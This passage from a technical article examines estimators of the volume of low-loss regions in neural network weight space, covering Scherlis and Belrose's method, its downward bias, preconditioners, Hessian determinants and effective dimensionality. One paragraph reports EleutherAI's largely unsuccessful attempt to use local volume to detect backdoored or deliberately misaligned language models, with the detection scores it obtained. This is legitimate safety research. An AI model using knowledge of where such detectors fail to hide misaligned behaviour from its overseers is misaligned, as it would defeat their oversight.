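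The difficulty comes from sampling uniform directions from a single anchor, not from high dimension alone. The ellipsoid is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) recounts how Dyer, Frieze and Kannan showed that random walks can estimate the volume of any convex body in time that grows only polynomially with the dimension. Their method builds a sequence of bodies in which neighbours have similar volumes, estimates the ratio for each pair, and multiplies the ratios, so no step depends on hitting a region that holds 10^−351 of the samples. But real low-loss regions need not be convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

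Physicists have the same problem when calculating free energies. They can find the free energy difference between two states by driving a system from one to the other many times and averaging an exponential of the work done. *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* explains that these averages often converge poorly because very rare runs dominate them. The volume estimator also averages an exponential, since rⁿ = exp(n ln r).

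### An unbiased volume with a biased logarithm

For a region of finite volume, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over more and more runs approaches the true volume. But almost every single run gives a volume that is far too low. Suppose an estimator returns 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.001. Its mean is about 1,001, but a single run will almost certainly return 1.

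Researchers report the logarithm of the volume, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased downward. In the small example, the base-ten logarithm of the estimate averages 0.006, while the logarithm of the mean is 3. Jensen's inequality gives the general rule for a concave function such as the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat V\big] \le \log \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V\big] = \log V$$

The two sides are equal only if the estimator always returns the same value. Scherlis and Belrose note that if log V̂ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in natural logarithms, the gap is σ²/2. This formula can badly underestimate the gap. For a single direction in the ellipsoid, σ is about 21.9, so the formula gives a gap of 240 nats, or 104 orders of magnitude. The actual gap is about 351. The directions that hold the volume are so far out in the tail that a normal curve fitted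 to the bulk of the samples does not describe them.

In practice, the averaging step barely averages. Suppose that, in a network with 269,722 parameters, the second-longest sampled radius is 1% shorter than the longest. It then contributes 10^−1,177 times as much to the sum. So to a very good approximation

$$\log \hat V \approx \log\omega_n + n\log r_{\max} - \log k$$

where r_max is the longest radius among the k directions. Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimate nearly coincided with the largest sample even in a network of only 4,810 parameters with 3,000 directions. The other 2,999 directions matter only because any of them might have turned out to be the longest. This makes comparisons fragile. As Fan and colleagues point out, a small basin can look larger than a big one if one of the random vectors happens to line up with a rare flat direction.

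The error is at least predictable in its sign. A volume cannot be negative, and the estimates average to V. If an estimate exceeded 10^m·V with a probability greater than 10^−m, those cases alone would push the average above V. Hence

$$P\big(\hat V \ge 10^m\,V\big) \le 10^{-m}$$

This is Markov's inequality, and it holds for any number of directions. The probability of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10^−100, and even that error is tiny when the logarithms run into the millions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound with very high confidence. It is also a lower bound on the volume of the connected sublevel set, because that set contains the star domain.

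The bound accounts only for randomness in the sampled directions, so it may not hold if the search overestimates the radii. Lower bounds on two volumes also don't determine which volume is larger.

### How much the samples scatter

Scherlis and Belrose also derive a formula for the scatter of the samples, but the version printed in their appendix has an extra factor of n. The derivation is short enough to repeat. Write the ellipsoid as the set of points x with xᵀAx ≤ 1, so that the eigenvalues of the matrix A are a_i = 1/R_i². Let Q = uᵀAu, which equals 1/r(u)². For a uniformly random unit vector, the average of u_i⁴ is 3/(n(n+2)), and the average of u_i²u_j² for two different coordinates is 1/(n(n+2)). Working out the mean and variance of Q from these gives

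$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = \bar a, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Q) = \frac{2}{n+2}\operatorname{Var}(a)$$

where ā and Var(a) are the mean and variance of the eigenvalues. This agrees with their result. The logarithm of a sample is n ln r = −(n/2) ln Q. When Q stays close to its mean, the variance of ln Q is about Var(Q)/ā². The factor n/2 enters squared, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(n\ln r\big) \approx \frac{n^2}{4}\cdot\frac{2}{n+2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\bar a^2} = \frac{n^2}{2(n+2)}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\bar a^2}$$

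If the proportions of large and small eigenvalues stay the same as n increases, this variance grows like n. The printed formula does not follow from the equation before it, because it has n³ in place of n². Its variance therefore grows like n².

Half of the ellipsoid's eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.01, so Var(a)/ā² is 0.96. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 21.9 nats, or 9.5 orders of magnitude, which matches a direct calculation from the exact distribution of the directions. The printed formula gives about 301 orders of magnitude.

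The correction makes the estimator look worse. At a fixed spectrum, the typical shortfall grows like n and the standard deviation only like √n, so as n increases, the samples fall further below the true volume while their spread shrinks relative to the shortfall. With 269,722 parameters and the same mix of radii, the shortfall would be about 95,000 orders of magnitude and the standard deviation about 156.

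Scherlis and Belrose report that their samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, and take this as confirmation that the standard deviation is of order n. The corrected formula allows a standard deviation that large if the spectrum is very uneven. If m roughly equal eigenvalues account for nearly all of the trace, with m much smaller than n, then Var(a)/ā² is about n/m and the variance is about n²/(2m). For a network of 3.4 million parameters with 1,000 such steep directions, the standard deviation would be about 33,000 orders of magnitude. A standard deviation of order n therefore suggests that a few steep directions dominate the curvature, since high dimension alone does not generally produce it.

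### Whether the error cancels in a comparison

Fan and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that numerical errors don't matter if they are smaller than the differences between minima. They compare relative sizes for a fixed architecture rather than trusting absolute values. They also think a local volume may be more meaningful than the full one, since the full low-loss region may be infinite and contain networks with very different test losses.

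Their checks are reasonable. The trends were the same with 50 directions as with 500, although every volume was smaller with 50. Lowering the loss threshold by a factor of ten did not change the trends either. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they compared networks trained on very little data with networks trained on the full dataset, using the loss on the small dataset for both. The two sets of radii did not overlap, so the maximum, mean and minimum radius would all rank the networks the same way. The ranking was less clear on the two-spirals problem, where the choice of threshold could reverse it.

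These checks rule out sampling noise as the source of the trends, but they cannot detect a bias that differs between basins. Let b_A be the amount by which the estimate for basin A falls short in the logarithm, and b_B the same for basin B. Then

$$\log\hat V_A - \log\hat V_B = (\log V_A - \log V_B) - (b_A - b_B)$$

The biases cancel if the two ellipsoids have the same radii up to a common factor, regardless of their orientation. If every radius of A is c times the corresponding radius of B, the samples for A are cⁿ times larger, so the comparison is right on average even if both volume estimates are wrong. If the radii differ by more than a common factor, the biases may not cancel and can make the smaller ellipsoid appear larger.

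Let A be an ellipsoid with half its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 10, and let B be a ball of radius 2. The estimator is exact for a ball because the radius is the same in every direction. The table gives the typical estimate in units of the unit ball's volume.

| | A: half the radii 1, half 10 | B: all radii 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True volume | 10^500 | 10^301 |
| Estimate from 50 directions | 10^169 | 10^301 |
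| Estimate from 500 directions | 10^176 | 10^301 |
| Estimate from 1,000,000 directions | 10^193 | 10^301 |

A's volume is 199 orders of magnitude larger than B's, yet the estimator ranks B far ahead at any feasible number of directions. This wrong ranking would pass all the checks. It is the same with 50 directions as with 500, and the same at any threshold, because for a quadratic loss changing the threshold rescales all the radii in both basins by the same factor. The two basins' sampled radii also don't overlap, since A's cluster around 1.41 with a standard deviation of 0.03 and B's are all exactly 2.

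The defence therefore requires the true difference between two basins to exceed the difference between their biases, which is harder to establish than a difference larger than the noise. For ellipsoids, the ranking is correct if, when each basin's radii are sorted from longest to shortest, A's radius is at least as long as B's at every position. Both the true volume and the typical estimate are then at least as large for A, though the size of the gap may still be wrong. Basins that differ mainly in overall sharpness could plausibly meet this condition. A basin that is tighter than another in a few steep directions but looser in many flat ones would not, and the estimator would tend to underestimate its volume.

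Scherlis and Belrose's measurements give some idea of how unequal the bias is in real networks. They compared the plain estimator with an improved one that samples flat directions more often. During the training of Pythia 31M, the improved estimates were modestly higher throughout and followed a parallel trend, which is consistent with a roughly constant bias. For an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, both estimators ranked the normally trained network above a poisoned one. But the plain estimate for the normal network came almost entirely from a single outlying direction, whose value nearly reached the bulk of the improved samples. The size of the difference between the two networks' plain estimates therefore depended heavily on happening to sample that direction.

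## Better estimates by sampling flat directions more often

Uniform sampling underestimates the volume because it almost never draws the long, flat directions. The natural remedy is to draw those directions more often and correct for having done so. Scherlis and Belrose do this with a preconditioner, an n-by-n matrix P that stretches space along some perpendicular axes and shrinks it along others. They draw a uniform unit vector u as before, compute v = Pu, and measure the radius in the direction v̂ = v/|v|. The estimate from k directions is

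$$\hat V = \omega_n\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r(\hat v_i)^n}{|v_i|^n}$$

Dividing by |v|ⁿ is the importance-sampling correction, which can be derived by applying the inverse of P to the whole low-loss region. P has determinant 1, so this changes the region's shape but not its volume. The boundary point at distance r(v̂) in the direction v̂ moves to distance r(v̂)/|v| in the direction u. The formula is therefore the plain estimator applied to the reshaped region, so it is also unbiased. It works well if the reshaped region is nearly a ball.

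For an ellipsoid, the reshaped region can be exactly a ball. Let P have the ellipsoid's own axes, with a stretch of R_i/G along axis i, where G is the geometric mean of the radii. Coordinate i of v̂ is then R_i u_i/(G|v|), and the formula for an ellipsoid's radius gives

$$\frac{1}{r(\hat v)^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{R_i^2}\Big(\frac{R_i u_i}{G|v|}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{G^2|v|^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2 = \frac{1}{G^2|v|^2}$$

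so r(v̂)/|v| = G in every direction. Every sample equals Gⁿ, the product of the radii, and one direction is enough to get the exact volume.

In the thousand-dimensional ellipsoid with half its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 10, G is √10. The matrix shrinks the short directions and stretches the long ones, both by a factor of √10. Typical samples now come from the directions that contain the volume, where rⁿ is about 10^851. The correction divides this by about 10^351, which gives the true factor of 10^500.

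A roughly correct matrix still helps a lot. If it stretches the long directions 5 times as much as the short ones, when the correct ratio is 10, a typical sample is about 10^452, which is 48 orders of magnitude too small. With uniform directions, a typical sample is 352 orders of magnitude too small. But a matrix that stretches the short directions by the factor meant for the long ones is much worse than no matrix, because a typical sample is then 850 orders of magnitude too small.

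### Why a larger estimate is a better one

The new estimator is unbiased for any fixed P with determinant 1, so Markov's inequality applies to it too. Large overestimates are practically impossible, but underestimates can be enormous. If two matrices give different estimates for the same region, the larger is almost certainly closer to the truth. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume, and the gap between the best estimate and the plain one is a lower bound on the plain estimator's error.

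Trying many matrices and keeping the largest estimate weakens the guarantee very little. With N matrices, the chance that any of them overestimates the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most N × 10^−m, so trying a thousand matrices raises this bound by a factor of 1,000. An error in the determinant matters far more. In a network with 4,810 parameters, a matrix that is 1% too small in every direction inflates the estimate by 21 orders of magnitude, and taking more samples would not reveal the mistake.

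### Where the matrix comes from

For a quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian. Real Hessians have some negative eigenvalues and many close to zero, which would make the formula break down or stretch some directions almost without limit. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use

$$P \propto V\,\frac{1}{|D|^{1/2}+\epsilon}\,V^{T}$$

where the columns of V are the Hessian's eigenvectors, D is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, and ε is a small constant that caps the stretch. They then rescale P to have determinant 1.

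The Hessian of a network with 4,810 parameters has 23 million entries, which is manageable. For Pythia 31M, it would have about 10^15. A smaller alternative is the Hessian's diagonal, which contains the curvature along each parameter's own axis. Computing the diagonal exactly takes as much computation as computing the whole matrix, but an approximation called HesScale is fast and reportedly very accurate.

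For networks of any size, the preconditioner P uses the running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the Adam optimizer already stores. This average is a rough guide to the curvature along that parameter's axis. Only its relative size across parameters matters, because rescaling P removes any common factor. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of this average plus a small constant, and P stretches the sampling directions by the same rule.

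A diagonal matrix can only stretch along the parameter axes, which is a serious restriction in principle. Consider the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the low-loss ellipse is about 14 times as long as it is wide. But the long axis lies at 45 degrees to both parameter axes, and the Hessian's two diagonal entries are equal. A diagonal preconditioner would therefore still sample directions uniformly and would not improve the estimate.

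### Gaussian volume along a ray

Scherlis and Belrose found that some of their regions have infinite ordinary volume. In their digits data, for example, several pixels are never used in the validation images, so the weights for those pixels can change without limit. They therefore measure a region's size under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights, which keeps the size finite.

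The radius alone no longer determines what a direction contributes, because the density changes along the way. It takes an integral along each ray:

$$\hat\mu = n\,\omega_n\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|v_i|^n}\int_0^{r(\hat v_i)}\rho(\theta+s\hat v_i)\,s^{n-1}\,ds$$

Here ρ is the density of the initial weights and θ is the anchor. (The published formula has u_i instead of v̂_i inside ρ, which must be a mistake, because the density has to be evaluated along the ray whose radius was measured.) If ρ is constant, the integral is ρrⁿ/n, and the result is the earlier estimator multiplied by ρ.

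In high dimension, nearly all of the integral comes from a short stretch of the ray. Suppose n is a million, each initial weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the anchor is at the origin. The density falls with distance while the factor s^(n−1) rises, and their product peaks sharply at a distance of about 1,000, with a width of about 0.7. A ray that stops at 900 contributes about 10^−4,500 times as much as one that passes the peak. Beyond the peak, extra length adds almost nothing, so even an infinitely flat direction contributes a finite amount.

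Ordinary numerical integration could easily miss such a narrow peak. Scherlis and Belrose instead approximate the logarithm of the integrand by a quadratic, so that the integral can be written in terms of the error function, erf. They report that the approximation error is smaller than the computer's rounding error. However, the zero-variance result no longer holds exactly. Even for an ellipsoid centred on the origin, rays in different directions pass through the Gaussian at different rates, so the samples vary somewhat.

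### The full Hessian barely helps

Scherlis and Belrose compared the preconditioners on the 4,810-parameter network they had trained to recognize handwritten digits. They drew 3,000 directions for each preconditioner and defined the region by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats on 773 held-out images. They tuned ε for each preconditioner, keeping the value that gave the largest estimate.

| Preconditioner | Best ε | Estimate |
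|---|---|---|
| None | – | Lowest, with the full Hessian |
| Full Hessian of the KL divergence | 0.1 | About the same as with none |
| Adam's average gradient | 0.001 | In between |
| Hessian diagonal | 0.01 | Much higher |
| HesScale approximation | 0.01 | Much higher |
| Adam's average squared gradient | 0.001 | Much higher |

The last three gave very similar results. The full Hessian should have done best, since it would be perfect for an ellipsoid and includes all the information in its diagonal. Scherlis and Belrose call its failure surprising and suggest it may be a form of overfitting, in which the flattest directions at the anchor are slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest. They don't know why restricting the stretch to the parameter axes helps so much.

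The best values of ε are consistent with the overfitting explanation. At ε = 0.1, the matrix stretches all directions with curvatures far below 0.01 by nearly the same amount, so the matrix that worked best discards most of the Hessian's information about how the flattest directions differ. Whatever the cause, the result is good evidence that the region is not close to an ellipsoid with the shape the Hessian predicts. If it were, every sample would be nearly the same, apart from the effects of ε and the Gaussian density.

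On Pythia 31M, only the Adam preconditioner was practical. With 1,000 directions, it raised the estimate and reduced the scatter of the samples. The new estimate was several standard deviations above most of the samples drawn without preconditioning, so Scherlis and Belrose doubt that sampling more directions uniformly could ever have matched it.

### One in 10^360,000,000

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights have about a one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) chance of landing in Pythia 31M's behavioural region, which they compare to guessing one particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. They used a threshold of 0.01 nats, averaged over 20 passages of text with 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. The region is a star domain of similar behaviour around Pythia's own weights, so it excludes equally good models that make different predictions,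 as well as exact functional copies of Pythia elsewhere in parameter space. The estimate is therefore not the chance of randomly drawing a language model as good as Pythia.

The exponent looks more precise than it is, because it mostly reflects the number of parameters. Doubling the region's width in every direction would multiply its ordinary volume by about 10^9,300,000, but would only change an exponent of −360 million to about −351 million. A volume estimate could therefore be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude while its exponent is off by only a few percent.

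The estimate corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of information, or 39 bits for each of the roughly 31 million parameters. The research group EleutherAI distributes the network as *pythia-31m* with 16-bit weights, so the whole network fits in about 0.5 billion bits. The two figures are consistent because the estimated probability is a lower bound, which makes 1.2 billion bits an upper bound on the information, though apparently a loose one as a measure of how compactly the network can be stored. Some of the excess probably comes from volume that the estimator missed. Some may also arise because training moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the initialization distribution, and a code based on that distribution needs many bits for unlikely values.

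### Checking the estimates

Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The test for a better preconditioner can show that one estimate is better than another, but not how much volume both miss. EleutherAI warns in the documentation for *Tyche*, its software library for the method, that it "can lead to dramatic underestimates of basin size". The documentation also describes Palamedes, a slower, unfinished tool meant to measure volumes more precisely by running a noisy form of gradient descent.

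Improving the estimate of each volume can make a comparison between them worse. Suppose two ellipsoids have the thousand-dimensional example's mix of radii, except that every radius of the second is 5% longer. The second's volume is then 21 orders of magnitude larger. The plain estimator greatly underestimates both volumes but typically ranks them correctly, at 10^148 and 10^170. With a perfect matrix for the first ellipsoid and the matrix with a stretch ratio of 5 for the second, the estimates become 10^500 and 10^473, which are much closer to the truth but in the wrong order. Scherlis and Belrose worry about this, so they show the plain estimate alongside the improved one. Agreement between the two is reassuring, though the plain estimator can also get the order wrong.

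The preconditioner also stops helping when the region is too large for local information to describe it. At thresholds of 10 nats or more on Pythia, it gave lower estimates than uniform sampling, although raising ε counteracted this. Such thresholds are extreme, but on the image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, the failure began at lower thresholds. A threshold of 10^−6 nats was too small for that classifier, because rounding errors kept the binary search from converging.

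Another method adapts the samples to the loss at each distance from the anchor. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) average exp(−100L) over all directions at a fixed distance, where L is the loss, including a penalty on large network weights. The penalty depends on direction in a known way, so they build it into the distribution of starting directions. They then introduce the rest of the loss gradually, discarding directions where it is high, copying those where it is low, and moving the copies around.

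Unlike Scherlis and Belrose, Bae and Jeong had an independent answer to check their estimates against. For a perceptron, a network with a single layer, a calculation from statistical physics predicts the result in the limit of infinitely many weights. Their estimates approached this prediction as they increased the number of weights from 40 to 320. This does test the sampling, but the test is easy because the perceptron's loss is convex and has no separate valleys.

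They then applied the method to networks with about 2,500 parameters. For networks trained on handwritten digits with randomized labels, the average weight fell sharply close to the solution, then rose again over an intermediate range of distances. With a quadratic loss, the average weight could only fall with distance from the minimum. Their solutions were not exactly at minima, but a separate check suggested that this alone did not explain the difference from networks trained on the true labels. Curvature at the anchor can therefore be a poor guide to the landscape further out, which may also explain why the preconditioner failed at high thresholds.

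### Later use of the estimator

Fan and colleagues cite the refined method but don't use its preconditioners. They scale each filter (a group of weights feeding one unit or channel) of a random direction by the size of the network's weights in that filter. This also favours some directions, but based on weight size rather than curvature, and their volume formula has no importance weight to correct for it. Their volumes are therefore not directly comparable with those of Scherlis and Belrose.

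EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later had less success using it to study inductive bias. The researchers tested whether local volume reflects the complexity of the function that a random network computes. Earlier research had found that extra layers and larger weights produce more complex functions, so networks with these features should also have smaller volumes. The researchers varied depth, weight scale and activation function, measured 100 random networks for each setting, and did not find this pattern. They also trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Volumes generally fell during training, but networks with two different activation functions had similar volumes even though one kind more often learned to generalize.

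Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume might eventually help detect backdoors, scheming or other hidden behaviour in models. EleutherAI tried it on language models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and it separated them poorly from aligned ones. Random changes to the weights changed the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less than the aligned models', the opposite of what the researchers expected. They also used local volume to flag individual inputs that cause anomalous behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, treating inputs with small volumes as anomalous scored 0.38, a more elaborate version scored 0.57, and the best method based on the network's internal activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI had no plans to continue this line of research.

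These failures are evidence against using local volume in practice, but weaker evidence against the preconditioned estimator. The inductive-bias study samples directions uniformly, and Tyche's general interface for language models did not support preconditioners. The misalignment test also drew only 25 directions. Poor estimates may therefore explain some of the results, but better estimates would not necessarily make volume a good measure of complexity.

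## Volume from curvature and from counting flat directions

If a low-loss region is an ellipsoid, its volume follows from the curvatures at the minimum, without any sampling of radii. Suppose the loss is zero at the minimum and quadratic around it. By the ½λr² rule, the ellipsoid's radius along a direction with curvature λ_i is √(2T/λ_i) for a threshold T. The volume is the unit ball's volume ω_n times the product of these radii, and the product of the curvatures is the determinant of the Hessian H, so

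$$V = \omega_n\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\lambda_i}} = \omega_n\,\frac{(2T)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

For example, with curvatures of 4 and 1 and a threshold of 0.02, the radii are 0.1 and 0.2 and the area is about 0.063. For two minima of the same network at the same threshold, the ratio of the volumes depends only on the determinants, so a minimum whose determinant is 100 times smaller has 10 times the volume.

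A single curvature of zero makes the formula give an infinite volume. This happens even in the two-parameter network with loss (ab−1)². At (1,1), all four entries of its Hessian are 2, so the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. At a threshold of 0.01, the eigenvalue of 4 gives the correct radius of 0.07 perpendicular to the valley. The eigenvalue of 0 gives an infinite radius along the tangent to the valley, where the true radius is 0.45. The loss at distance s along the tangent is s⁴/4, which has a second derivative of zero at the minimum. Large networks have many flat directions, some exactly flat because of symmetries, so the formula can almost never be used without modification.

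### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

The usual repair is to replace H by H + cI, where I is the identity matrix, which adds a small constant c to every eigenvalue. A flat direction then has a radius of √(2T/c) instead of an infinite one. If the network was trained with weight decay, c has a natural value, because a penalty of ½c|θ|² adds exactly c to every curvature. (It also moves the minimum slightly.)

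A Gaussian measure leads to a similar constant. To keep the integral simple, replace the sharp threshold with a weight of exp(−L/T), which is close to 1 where the loss is far below T and fades away above it. If the Gaussian has standard deviation σ in every direction and its centre is at the minimum, the total weight is

$$\mu = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{T}{T+\sigma^2\lambda_i}} = \frac{(T/\sigma^2)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\det\!\big(H+\tfrac{T}{\sigma^2}I\big)}}$$

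The constant is now T/σ². A flat direction contributes a factor of 1, since all of the Gaussian's weight in that direction counts. If the Gaussian is centred on zero, as initialization distributions usually are, a further factor reduces the volume when the minimum is far from zero along its steep directions.

The volume depends heavily on the constant c. Suppose all but 27 of the 269,722 directions in a network are exactly flat. Dividing c by 100 makes each flat direction 10 times as wide, so the volume grows by a factor of 10^269,695. The ratio of two minima's volumes is less sensitive to c. If one minimum has five more flat directions than the other, the same change in c multiplies the ratio by only 10^5.

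### Estimating the determinant of a large Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters has 10^14 entries, too many to store. But we can multiply it by a vector v without ever writing it down, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute it from two gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

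Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns such products into an estimate of the whole spectrum, meaning the distribution of the eigenvalues. For the determinant, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random unit vector v.
2. Multiply it by H again and again, say 90 times, each time removing the part that lies along the earlier vectors. This is the Lanczos algorithm, and it produces a 90-by-90 matrix that describes how H acts on those vectors.
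3. Find the eigenvalues ℓ_j of the small matrix. Give each one a weight w_j, the square of the first entry of its eigenvector. The weights add up to 1.
4. Compute the sum of w_j ln(ℓ_j + c), average it over several random vectors, and multiply by n. The result estimates ln det(H + cI).

The weighted sum approximates Σ v_i² ln(λ_i + c), where v_i is the component of v along the i-th eigenvector. Each v_i² averages 1/n, so the sum averages to the mean of ln(λ_i + c). With 90 steps, the small matrix would give the exact sum if the logarithm were replaced by any polynomial of degree up to 179, and such polynomials can closely approximate smooth functions.

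A random direction is far more informative in the Lanczos method than when we measure a radius along it. The method averages the logarithms of the curvatures, which determine the volume, whereas the radius depends on the average curvature. For the thousand-dimensional ellipsoid with half its radii equal to 1 and half equal to 10, a typical radius gave 10^148 instead of 10^500. One random vector in the Lanczos method gives 10^500 with a standard deviation of 22 orders of magnitude, and averaging over 100 vectors reduces this to about 2. Two multiplications per vector are enough because the ellipsoid has only two distinct curvatures. The method relies entirely on the region being an ellipsoid, and its estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

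Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used the method to plot spectra, replacing the logarithm with a narrow bell curve. On a network of 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute the exact curve, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, compared with a total area of about 1 under the curve. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, running the method with one random vector took about half as long as training the network.

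An estimate of the spectrum can be good enough to plot but too inaccurate for computing the determinant. Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero for most of training. They smoothed the spectrum with a bell curve whose standard deviation was about 0.003, so eigenvalues of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ look the same in the plot, although the corresponding radii differ by a factor of ten. The constant c therefore has to be well above the resolution of the method, but a c that large determines the basin's width in nearly every direction. Errors also grow with the size of the network. With 10 million parameters, an error of 0.001 in the average logarithm of the eigenvalues changes the volume by about 2,200 orders of magnitude.

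Granziol and Juarev applied the method to language models with up to 120 billion parameters. At that size they ran only ten Lanczos steps, so each random vector gave only ten points to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. This can reveal the extremes of the spectrum but not the logarithms of the small eigenvalues. The result also depends on the step size ε. If ε is too small, rounding errors dominate, and if it is too large, the formula averages the curvature over too long a distance. On Pythia-160M, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly only for ε between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

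The 120-billion-parameter model had very large negative eigenvalues on the text they used, so its loss still fell steeply in some directions. Adding a small constant c to the eigenvalues can't fix this, because if λ_i + c is still negative, the quadratic has no minimum in that direction and the ellipsoid doesn't exist. The KL divergence from the anchor avoids this problem because the anchor is always its minimum.

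Computing a determinant for each layer and multiplying them would take much less computation, but it ignores curvature between layers. Granziol and Juarev split a 0.6-billion-parameter model into 28 layers and found that leaving out these cross-layer terms changed the Hessian-vector products by 94% on average. When a Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the product of the layer determinants is never smaller than the true determinant, so this shortcut never overestimates the volume. For example, a two-parameter Hessian with 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it has a determinant of 0.0199, but treating each parameter separately gives 1, which makes the estimated volume about seven times too small.

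### Why the trace is a poor substitute

The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, is much easier to estimate than the determinant. We can average the second derivative of the loss along random directions and multiply by n. But large eigenvalues can dominate the trace, whereas a given percentage change in any eigenvalue has the same effect on the determinant.

A minimum with 20 curvatures of 10 and 9,980 curvatures of 0.001 has a trace of about 210. Dividing all the small curvatures by ten lowers the trace by 4% and raises the volume by 4,990 orders of magnitude. Halving the 20 large curvatures instead lowers the trace by 48% and multiplies the volume by only 1,024. Ranking the two changes by their effect on the trace would therefore give the wrong order for their effect on the volume.

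Real networks have so many small eigenvalues that together they can contribute substantially to the trace. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalization (a common method of rescaling activations), Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the sum of absolute values. The trace therefore reflects the flat directions to some extent, but it adds their curvatures, whereas the volume depends on their product. Negative eigenvalues also distort the trace because they cancel positive ones. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet at the end of training, the positive eigenvalues summed to 0.449 and the negative ones to −0.434, in the units of the normalized spectrum. The trace is therefore about 60 times smaller than the sum of absolute values, and would make the landscape seem that much flatter.

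### Counting the directions that are not flat

Another approach treats the smallest curvatures as exactly zero and counts the rest. Suppose the solutions inside some bounded region, such as a large box, form a smooth surface, and let k now stand for the number of non-flat directions, those in which the loss rises quadratically away from the surface. The low-loss region is a thin layer around the surface, and its cross-section is a k-dimensional ellipsoid. Its volume is therefore about

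$$V \approx F\,\omega_k\,\frac{(2T)^{k/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_k}}$$

where F is the size of the surface itself, its length if it is a curve or its area if it is two-dimensional. The threshold enters only through T^(k/2), so lowering it by a factor of 100 divides the volume by 10^k. Of two solution surfaces, the one with fewer non-flat directions loses volume more slowly. At a low enough threshold it has the larger volume, however steep its non-flat directions are.

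*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this count to explain which solutions training prefers. For a network with one output, let g_i be the gradient of its output on training example i with respect to the parameters. A small move at right angles to g_i leaves that output unchanged, to first order. If the network fits every example exactly and the loss is the sum of squared errors, the Hessian is

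$$H = 2\sum_i g_i g_i^{T}$$

so the number of non-flat directions is the number of independent gradients. It is at most the number of training examples and is smaller if some gradients are combinations of others. In the two-parameter network, the one example has the gradient (1,1), which gives the Hessian above, with one non-flat direction.

According to Hebbar, gradients become dependent mainly when a network discards information early. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. If ten examples produce identical activations at a layer with only five parameters before it, their gradients span at most six dimensions, five for the early parameters and one for the part they share. A network that ignores irrelevant detail would therefore have fewer non-flat directions, and Hebbar suggests that gradient descent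 would reach its solution surface from a larger region of parameter space.

The last step is a conjecture about basins of attraction, and Hebbar's own experiments gave it little support. In networks with about 20 parameters and four examples, the dimension of the solution surface was a poor predictor of which solution training found. Adding parameters made training less likely to find a solution with unusually many flat directions. Hebbar guessed that this happened because the less flat basins had become more numerous.

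Having more parameters than training examples also doesn't guarantee flat directions, because a classifier has several outputs per example. With ten classes, the probabilities for each image have nine degrees of freedom, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 impose up to 450,000 constraints. A network with 269,722 parameters has fewer parameters than this, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it has any flat directions.

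Real spectra rarely have a clean gap between zero and non-zero anyway. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revive a softer count that David MacKay used in 1992, the effective dimensionality

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

Effective dimensionality counts eigenvalues far above the constant z as about 1 and those far below it as about 0. Among image classifiers wide enough to fit CIFAR-100, wider networks had lower effective dimensionality and generalized better. Maddox and colleagues also found that moving networks along their flattest directions barely changed their predictions on training or test images. This suggests that a network's flattest directions mostly lead to networks that behave like it, at least nearby.

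Effective dimensionality has an exact meaning in terms of volume. If we differentiate the logarithm of the Gaussian-weighted volume μ with respect to ln T, we get

$$\frac{d\ln\mu}{d\ln T} = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+T/\sigma^2}$$

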